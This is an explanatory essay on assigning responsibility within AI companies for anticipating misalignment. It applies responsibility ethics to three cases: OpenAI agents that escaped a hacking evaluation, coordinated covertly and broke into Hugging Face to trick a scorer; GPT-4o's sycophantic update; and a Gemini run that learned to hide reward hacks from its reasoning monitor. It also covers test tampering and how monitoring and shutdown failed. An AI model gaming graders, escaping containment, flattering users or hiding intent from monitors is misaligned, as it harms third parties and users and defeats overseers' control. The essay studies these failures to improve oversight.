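# Who inside an AI company should be responsible for anticipating misalignment

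## What a duty to anticipate misalignment is, and who could hold it

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. Suppose a user asks an AI coding assistant to fix a faulty function so that it passes its automated tests. The assistant could repair the function, or it could rewrite the tests so that the faulty function passes. The tests pass either way, but the user wanted the repair. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) that took similar shortcuts with access to a company's servers or a customer's accounts could do much more harm.

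Much of this behaviour results from choices that people made. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, define misalignment for a panel of experts as conflict with human goals or values, especially those of designers or users, and note that humans may introduce it during design and development. One route they list is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the task that the score should measure. If people introduce the fault, some of them are well placed to anticipate it, but it is much less clear whose job that is, because so many people work on a frontier model.

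### How a frontier model is made, and who decides what

Companies use different job titles and divide the work differently, but the stages are broadly the same. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. Executives set the computing budget. A training-run lead, the person in charge of a given run, chooses the network's size and the mix of data, and decides what to do when something looks wrong midway. The coding assistant has no settled habits at this stage, though its training data includes many examples of programmers cheating on tests.

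A model picks up its habits in reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Environment designers build the tasks, such as a copy of a software project with a bug and a set of tests. Reward designers write the grader. Suppose the grader gives one point whenever all the tests pass, and the model can edit the test file. Changing the tests then scores the same as fixing the bug, and may take fewer steps. The reward designer could probably have spotted this in ten minutes, but may have had dozens of other graders to write that month. The training-run lead chooses which environments go into the run and whether to pause it when scores jump suspiciously. Alignment researchers, who study how to make models do what people intend, may read samples of the model's attempts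 and find the problem, but they typically advise the lead and don't control the run themselves.

Evaluators test the model during and after training, and their choice of tests determines what the company will not find out. An evaluator who measures only whether the code passes will record the tampering model as an improvement. Even an evaluator who catches the tampering usually reports it to someone else, who decides what to do about it.

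Well before a model's public release, staff often use it to write code and run experiments on its successor. Security staff decide which passwords and servers it can access and whether it can connect to the internet. Research managers decide how much work it can do unsupervised. The model's habit of rewriting tests now affects the company's own software, possibly including the software that monitors the model.

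At release, product managers propose the date, the features and the customers. Executives approve or delay the release. The board appoints the chief executive and can in principle refuse a release, although few board members will have read a grader.

In the example, the reward designer has the best view of the fault, while the training-run lead and the executives have the clearest stop authority, meaning the power to halt a training run, test or release without first getting agreement. A company might assume that whoever can best see a fault can also stop the work. The designer's warning has to reach those with stop authority through escalation, the passing of a warning to someone with more authority under a set procedure, and it can be lost at any step.

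### A duty is different from blame

A forward-looking duty is an obligation to make sure someone foresees and prevents a future harm. The duty-holder, the person or body with that obligation, doesn't have to do all the work personally. A training-run lead who has a competent colleague check every grader has met the duty as fully as one who checks them all alone.

Ordinary talk of "responsibility" confuses a duty to anticipate misalignment with several other things. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish them by adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. A person is causally responsible for an event if they are one of its causes. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties attached to a position. Liability is exposure to legal sanction, and moral responsibility, in the sense that matters most here, is exposure to blame.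 Porter and colleagues insist that having a role's duties does not by itself make anyone liable or blameworthy, and that punishing a role-holder who does not meet the further conditions for liability or blame is scapegoating.

*The Responsibilities of Engineers*, a textbook chapter by van de Poel and Royakkers (2011), gives the four usual conditions for blame: the person did something wrong, helped cause the result, could have foreseen it, and was free to act otherwise. Accountability is milder and means that the person must explain and justify a decision to others afterwards.

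If the reward designer reviewed the grader carefully but missed a loophole that no competent reviewer would have caught, the designer is one of the causes of the tampering and may have to account for it, but has fulfilled the duty and deserves no blame. A designer who never checked the grader has broken the duty even if the grader happens to be sound and nothing goes wrong, and a company that judges its staff only by incidents will not notice the breach.

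### What keeping the duty looks like

The political scientist Mark Bovens uses the term active responsibility for noticing threats and acting on them before harm occurs. His book *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998) covers this in one part and passive responsibility, which applies after the event, in another. Van de Poel and Royakkers list five features of active responsibility, taken from Bovens. Each has a fairly concrete meaning for someone who designs a reward.

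- **Adequate perception of threatened violations of norms.** The designer notices, before the run starts, that the grader pays for tampering. In practice this means reading some of the highest-scoring attempts, since the average score looks just as good when the model cheats.
- **Consideration of the consequences.** The designer asks where the habit might travel. A model that has learned to satisfy a checker by altering the checker may do the same to an accounting rule or a security alarm.
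- **Autonomy, the ability to make one's own moral decisions.** The lead wants the environment by Friday and a colleague says that the evaluators will catch any problem. The designer forms a judgement anyway.
- **Conduct based on a verifiable and consistent code.** The designer puts every grader through the same written review and keeps the record, so that somebody else can check it, and does not go easy on the environments that raise the headline score.
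- **Taking role obligations seriously.** The designer treats the review as part of the job and escalates a fault that a rewritten grader cannot fix.

These are mostly qualities of a person, and van de Poel and Royakkers describe active responsibility as a matter of attitude or character. None of the five gives the designer any power over the run, so a designer could have them all, write an excellent warning, and still see the run begin the next day.

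### Many hands, and duties that nobody picks up

When several people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone responsible for the whole. Philosophers and political scientists call this the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, illustrates it with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and nobody had checked them. The designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Several people were responsible for something, but it was difficult to work out who was responsible for what, and how much.

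In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that searching for guilty individuals either punishes people who could not have prevented the outcome or leaves most of the harm unexplained, because the damage exceeds the sum of everyone's mistakes. He also objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because this treats all its members alike, whatever they did, and some individual still has to carry out the reforms. He rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person it would excuse each of the others too, leaving nobody responsible.

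Thompson proposes that an organisation assign responsibility in advance by naming particular people to oversee its structure. Their job is to watch for defects in how the organisation works and to change them or recommend changes. If the actions of many people then combine to cause a disaster, someone can still be judged on whether they carried out a defined duty. The overseers need to be independent, so that pressure does not distort their judgement, and they need to know the organisation well. Thompson concedes that these requirements are in tension, since the best inside knowledge tends to come from friendships with the people under scrutiny. For example, an alignment researcher who sits beside the training team will hear over lunch about an odd jump in scores, but will also find it harder to tell the team to stop.

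Naming an overseer does not guarantee that the overseer will act. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four ways responsibility can be lacking when AI is involved. Three concern blame or explanation after the fact. The fourth, the active responsibility gap, is the risk that people who design, use or interact with AI will not see their obligations or will not act on them. Some people may not know they have the obligation, like an imagined manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that limiting the harm from its products is not her job. Others may know but lack the ability or motivation to act, like a soldier who understands the law of war but has had too little training on a new weapon or cannot resist pressure from superiors.

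The distinction matters when assigning duties because the solutions differ. A product manager who thinks alignment is the alignment team's job needs a clearer job description. An evaluator who has three days to do three weeks of testing already has a clear job description, but needs more time or the authority to move the release date.

"Responsibility gap" is a contested term, and *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. Its narrower point about active responsibility, that a duty can exist formally while nobody is in a position to perform it, is more useful for deciding who should look for misalignment.

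### Can anyone owe a duty to foresee the unpredictable?

A serious objection to this duty is that nobody may be able to fulfil it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias posed a version of this objection in 2004, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise as a dilemma: responsibility requires knowledge and control, and machines that learn weaken both, so society must either give up such machines or accept that no person is responsible for what they do. Matthias had blame in mind, but the argument also applies to duties, because people cannot have a duty to do what they cannot do. Reward designers are experimenting. They cannot say in advance how a huge network will respond to a grader, and once a model is in use they may have no way to intervene.

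The answer depends on what the duty-holder has to foresee. Thompson holds officials who plead ignorance responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they did not predict the particular act of a particular subordinate. An oil executive need not foresee which procedure a drilling team will skip, but should know that strong incentives to finish fast make skipping one more likely. The tampering example easily meets this standard. No one could say when in training the model would first edit a test file, but anyone in the field could say that counting passing tests while leaving the tests open to editing encourages tampering.

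Another reply is that people choose to build these systems and choose when to release them. A company can know before release that it cannot predict what a model will do, or that it could not recall the model afterward. If it goes ahead, it does so knowing the risk. The duty can also consist of things people are able to do now without predicting the model's behavior, such as testing the system, monitoring it in use, keeping a way to intervene, and asking how it will affect people. On this view, unpredictability changes what the duty requires but does not remove it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, concluding that because developers often cannot tell what an autonomous system will decide, they must think more carefully than other designers about its possible side effects.

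This seems right, but nobody can take every precaution, so the duty needs a standard of care, the level of competence and caution that a profession or court expects of a practitioner. Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse with no one to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would treat AI the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. The objection therefore survives in a weaker form. The duty is clear for familiar kinds of failure, but for kinds that nobody has yet seen it is only a duty to look for them, and an outsider will struggle to tell afterwards whether someone looked hard enough.

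### Experts point at the company

The best recent evidence on whom specialists hold responsible is a survey by Saeri and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the rest of the panel's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk, including misalignment, and each expert judged only the areas they knew. For each risk, they scored seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

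Developers of general-purpose models and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) each received a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Users and members of the public scored 2 or 3 on most risks, although the panel thought them the most vulnerable. The experts' average estimate of the chance that misalignment would have catastrophic results within five years fell by eight percentage points, to 9 per cent, when they assumed pragmatic precautions.

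The seven types of actor are two sorts of developer, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users and affected stakeholders. None is a position inside a company. One panellist gave developers the top rating because "they decide the model design, structure, critical parameters", but a company decides only through the people in it. The survey also had no separate questions about who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. Of the 227 panellists whose type of employer the study records, nine worked at a frontier AI company, so few of them were judging from the inside. The study is good evidence of how specialists expect responsibility to be divided among organisations, but it doesn't settle who inside a company should hold it.

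That step matters because, as Saeri and colleagues warn, responsibility shared among many actors can end up in an "accountability sink", where none of them holds it. They have separate organisations in mind, but the same thing would happen inside one company if the reward designer trusted the evaluators to anticipate misalignment, the evaluators trusted the executives, and the executives trusted the reward designer.

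### Three ways to assign the duty

In a role-based model, duties belong to a position in the company and pass to whoever fills it. For example, the reward designer for coding tasks must check each grader for tampering, and when that designer leaves, the next one takes over the check. Thompson's named overseers are a version of this. A role-based model can define duties very precisely and assign them to the people who have the relevant information. But the duties depend on the employer, who defines the role and can change it. Van de Poel and Royakkers add that one person often has several roles with conflicting demands. For instance, someone may owe the company loyalty as an employee but also owe it, as an engineer, sound technical advice that it may not want.

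In a licensure model, duties come with a personal licence to practise, which a professional board can revoke. Medicine works this way, as do some branches of engineering, where a professional code sets out what the licence-holder owes to the public. The duty stays with the person when they change employers, and a manager cannot waive it. A reward designer who could lose their licence would have a reason, independent of the company's goodwill, to refuse a carelessly designed grader. The board would need a standard of care to judge people by, which the foreseeability objection left unsettled. It would also have to decide which of the many people around a training run need a licence.

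In a collective-duty model, a team, a company or a workforce holds the duty as a group. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can owe anything beyond what its members owe. Porter and colleagues, for instance, allow that institutions have moral duties but trace these back to the people in them. The model is attractive because some misalignment may come from a combination of choices that are each harmless alone, such as a slightly loose grader, an evaluation that missed it and a generous set of permissions. No single role covers the combination, but a group could. The group still has to turn its duty into tasks for particular people; otherwise the duty may go unfulfilled.

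Companies can mix these models, and a past failure shows more about how they work in practice than an organisation chart does. Four questions help in examining such a failure. The first is who had the information, since people can't fulfil a duty to act if they never learn what their colleagues know. The second is whose job it was to act, since several people may have seen the problem and each assumed that it belonged to another team. The third is who could stop the work, and whether that person heard of the danger in time. The fourth is what people risked by speaking up. Van de Poel and Royakkers consider an engineer who goes along with a project because refusing would end any chance of promotion. They judge that such a person remains responsible, though somewhat less so than one who joined freely. A company that wants warnings has to plan for engineers who know about a fault and have the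 job of reporting it, but may keep quiet to protect their careers.

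## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that act through software tools instead of only writing replies). The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were behind it, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

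The agents behaved like the coding assistant that edits its own tests, but on a much larger scale. OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, to examine what the agents did. The two organisations found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

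OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, employees saw part of the problem three times in the seven weeks before the break-in.

### The first sighting, in late May

That spring OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended most of the agents in these runs to work separately, and many to work offline. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised inside one of OpenAI's software services. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what its job was or whether the team told anyone.

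A pause at this point could have done more good than a later one, because the model that later drove the break-in was still being trained. OpenAI later reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the agents probed their surroundings more as training went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. In some cases the training procedure had rewarded the probing. Stopping the run in May might have kept the model from learning some of this behaviour, as well as closing a leak. On the same day, agents in unrelated research had made unauthorised changes on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in and does not say that anyone noticed it then, but a team that checked the logs after the first sighting would have had a fair chance of finding it.

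It is hard to establish what the team was supposed to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May, two days after the sighting, lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI may learn of a safety incident. It also refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which has procedures for judging an incident's severity and notifying the right teams. So a reporting channel existed, at least on paper, but the framework does not specify which sightings researchers should report. The internal plan may be more specific. The framework makes two corporate entities, one American and one Irish, responsible for legal compliance. Its risk assessments apply mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and this model was a prototype for internal use.

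### The alert of 27 June

A month later a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity in the research environment. This warning went to people whose job was to assess such alerts, and they traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They also found that the agents were using the message board and had found a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

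OpenAI uses the word "advised", which suggests that somebody else could have decided differently, but OpenAI does not say who. Stopping would have been a fairly small setback, since a company can run a test again.

A charitable explanation is that the on-call staff may have mistaken the agents' activity for part of the test. OpenAI runs ExploitGym with its usual safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do, and a model that probes a network during a hacking test can look like it is doing its assigned work. To tell the difference, the on-call staff needed to know what the test permitted, which the evaluators knew. According to Forlini, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation to what their agents were doing. OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff consulted those researchers.

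### The compromise of 5 July and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the software service and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

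The leaders of this response clearly had the authority to stop the tests, because the tests had already stopped and the open question was whether to restart them. But they lacked information. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet the responders of 27 June had identified the message board themselves only eight days earlier, so the information had been lost within incident response as well as on the way there.

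The rebuild made the loss worse. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's companion to the technical report, mentions that the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage, but the new service held no trace of the agents' messages.

The responders found a hole and patched it, which looks respectable as ordinary security work. But a security team would expect a human intruder to come back and try another way in, and this intruder was a model that OpenAI was about to start running again. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), says the security team knew that agents were exploiting the service but did not add monitoring that would catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Williams can speak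 of negligence because computer security already has something like a standard of care for a compromised server, while AI training has no equivalent.

### Two weeks to find out and shut down

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, exchanging some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

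OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July. The two companies compared findings the next day, found that both were examining the same stolen credentials, and realised that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

By then nobody disputed the need to stop, but stopping still took more than a week. OpenAI first halted the ExploitGym runs. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running. Authority to stop a model is less useful when nobody has a complete list of where the model is running.

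### Why the warnings went nowhere

In August OpenAI did not explain why the staff who knew about the message board had not told the leaders of the July response. It said it was still reviewing the process and operating practices involved. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from any OpenAI employee. The outside review could not supply that reasoning either, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, after the three missed chances. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation process.

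Any explanation is therefore partly a guess, but the most likely one is that each group saw something that looked ordinary within its own speciality. Researchers routinely see models cheat. OpenAI describes reward hacking as common in training, and says most of it consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. To a security responder, the same events looked like a vulnerable server. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running log of its findings, that it first understood the case primarily as a security issue and only later as one of models resorting to misaligned strategies. It also had separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. A model that attacks its own test environment falls under both plans, and each group could reasonably have thought that someone else was responsible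 for the part outside its speciality.

People may also have stayed silent out of fear, but there is no public evidence that anyone kept quiet in May or June to protect their career. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, which Nguyen and colleagues find telling, but those dismissals came too late to explain what people did in the spring.

OpenAI answered the criticism in one sentence, writing that with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS quotes the company as saying "should have triggered", which comes close to admitting a neglected duty rather than just a missed opportunity.

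The appeal to hindsight is partly fair, because nobody reading the alert of 27 June could have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face two weeks later. But Thompson's test requires only that trouble of that kind was foreseeable, and by late June OpenAI's staff had already seen agents cross their boundaries. The appeal is strongest for the on-call staff, who were judging a hacking test in an environment that the company believed to be sealed. It is much weaker for the restart on 7 July, two days after responders had found that the agents had taken over a server.

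Nguyen and colleagues go further, describing the case as a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from the first sighting to the last shutdown. They argue that calling the agents "rogue" hides the role of the managers who set the goals and the guardrails. They write that OpenAI "ignored" the first signs and "overrode" the June alert, but both words are stronger than the evidence supports. The team in May may have reported what it saw to someone who did nothing, and the staff in June investigated the alert before they misjudged it. Still, Nguyen and colleagues are right that investigators should begin by asking who decided what. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries and may obtain the internal messages that would answer that question. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that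 OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about a similar incident, so the public record may have other gaps.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Neither company appears to have published an account like OpenAI's of which staff knew, who decided and when. Almost everything critics hold against OpenAI comes from its own chronology, so it would be unfair to conclude that it is the worst organised of the three.

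### New duties on paper

OpenAI's plan includes many engineering changes, such as stronger isolation and tighter limits on internet access. The part about responsibility is a new misalignment protocol, which OpenAI is adding to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The table compares the protocol with what happened between May and July.

| Duty | May to July 2026 | Plan of August 2026 | Status in August |
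|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that behaviour is serious | Apparently left to whoever saw it | Severity triggers: listed behaviours that require escalation, with a set response for each level | In development |
| Joining the response | OpenAI does not say which teams took part | The plan names the teams that must take part, including safety and security | Promised |
| Pausing, containing, notifying outsiders and restarting | OpenAI does not say who decided | Decision rights: the plan states who may take each decision | Promised |
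| Pausing when a severe alert remains unexplained | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | Safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the work after 30 minutes | In use |

Under the severity triggers, an engineer who notices a problem does not have to judge how serious it is. An engineer who sees two agents exchanging notes, for example, may not know whether this is a curiosity or an emergency. The plan lists unauthorised coordination between agents, along with attempts to get around a boundary, among the behaviours that may indicate misalignment, so the engineer would only have to recognise the behaviour and report it.

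OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the most concrete change, a 30-minute rule for responding to serious alerts. Automated monitors examine a model's actions and written reasoning, and aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If the alert suggests that the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

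The new rule reverses the burden of proof. In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Tracing an alert to a known test would not be enough to justify continuing, because the alert could still be correct. If the June alert had counted as severe, the on-call staff would have had to stop the run or show that no boundary had been crossed.

The rule still has weak points. It gives the duty to several teams at once, which creates the problem of many hands, since each team may assume that another is responding to the page. OpenAI seems aware of this, and said in August that it was working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. The rule also begins with an automated alert, whereas the first warning in this case came from people. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in,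 but one team noticed the agents in May, more than six weeks before it. What happens after a sighting like that depends on the triggers and the escalation protocol, which were unfinished.

Most of these duties also begin only once a model has misbehaved. Whoever chose the test might have had an earlier duty to check it for impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. An evaluator who had checked for them beforehand could have removed them or given the agents a way to give up. OpenAI plans to audit its models for new kinds of misalignment and to set thresholds for intervening during training, but its August plan does not make anyone responsible for this check.

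### What OpenAI has put into effect

The 30-minute rule was already in force when OpenAI described it on 18 August. It covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. These expensive decisions show that OpenAI's leaders could stop work once they were convinced of the danger.

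On 20 September, soon after the repairs, another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training but its kill switch failed. The failure was in the equipment, since someone had the authority to stop the work and used it.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This proposal comes closer to a duty to anticipate misalignment, because a training-run lead would have to make the case for safety before anything went wrong. OpenAI presented it as an early guideline and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

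Progress on detection and shutdown is easier to see. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring that let human responders intervene before an incident grows. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which appears to be the one the company promised in August. OpenAI published a further statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools, a wider range than in August. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that work stops automatically if a model reaches the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving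 the order.

A fast switch would have shortened the shutdown in late July, but it would not have changed the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July, when staff chose to let the tests run. Those decisions depend on who has the authority to make them. In August OpenAI promised to settle that question, but it did not name a role.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also moved responsibility for other risks, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff within existing teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team and said that its research leaders in these areas all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The arrangement puts the people who assess a danger close to those who create it, which gives them inside knowledge but takes away some of the independence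 that Thompson wanted overseers to have.

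## Two training mistakes: GPT-4o in 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in 2026

OpenAI's staff had no chance to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face until the agents were already misbehaving. The people who set a model's rewards can act earlier, because their choices shape what the model learns to do. OpenAI and Google have each described a case where those choices went wrong. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users. In October 2026, Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon described a training run in which a misplaced penalty had taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

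### How the GPT-4o update learned to flatter

The fullest account of the first case is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which appeared a week after the updated model's release. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The updated GPT-4o complimented users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

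In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The result depends on the weight of each signal as well as what it measures. Suppose a user wants to quit a steady job to sell candles. The model could respond cautiously by asking about savings, or flatter the user by praising their courage. In this invented example, the main reward signal gives the cautious answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on user approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has a tenth of the weight, the cautious answer scores higher, by 0.67 to 0.54. If approval has four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Adding a new signal can therefore reverse a result even if nobody changes how the old one scores answers.

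The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A reward designer who tested only the thumbs signal could therefore have honestly reported that it was an improvement.

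The combined model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But one of the standard measures in these A/B tests is thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably have passed because of its flattery.

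None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI can't easily blame this on a lack of foresight, because its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not yet made that work part of its release process.

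### A warning that nobody had to answer

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, a practice it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the new model felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because trial users had liked the model, and it later called this "the wrong call".

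The decision was less foolish than it looks now. A feeling that something is off does not identify a fault, and testers presumably have such feelings about models that turn out to be fine, so a company that blocked a release every time would release very little. But delaying this update would have done little harm, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o. Someone could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, looked for a pattern and written a quick test for it.

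Nobody had a clear obligation to do this. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. Testers could say the model's personality seemed wrong, but the process did not require anyone to resolve the concern before launch.

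OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could evidently withdraw a model quickly once convinced of a problem, but this problem became clear only through public use.

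OpenAI responded by changing its approval rules. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

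Under these rules a tester's unease can stop a release, which is an improvement. But OpenAI did not say which role gives the approval, how strong a warning must be, or whether the approver has to answer it in writing. Whoever decides must still weigh the testers' impressions against the quantitative results, as someone did in April. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for security alerts is stricter, because an unexplained alert is enough to stop the work. A similar rule for testers could hold the launch until someone had investigated the complaint and recorded the result, without giving each tester a veto.

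### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps people watch for misalignment, because when a model is about to cheat, its intent often appears there. Training a model not to express such intent is risky. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

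Google made this mistake by accident in a run that Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. They use the run to explain why Google avoids penalising a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and "not part of any production model", so the error did not shape Argon.

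During the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, while the frequency of words related to hacking, in the sense of cheating on the task, fell by 61 per cent. Anyone who tracked only those words would have thought that the model was becoming more honest. The share of its reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

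The two increases compound. If the 26 per cent rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable Google run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

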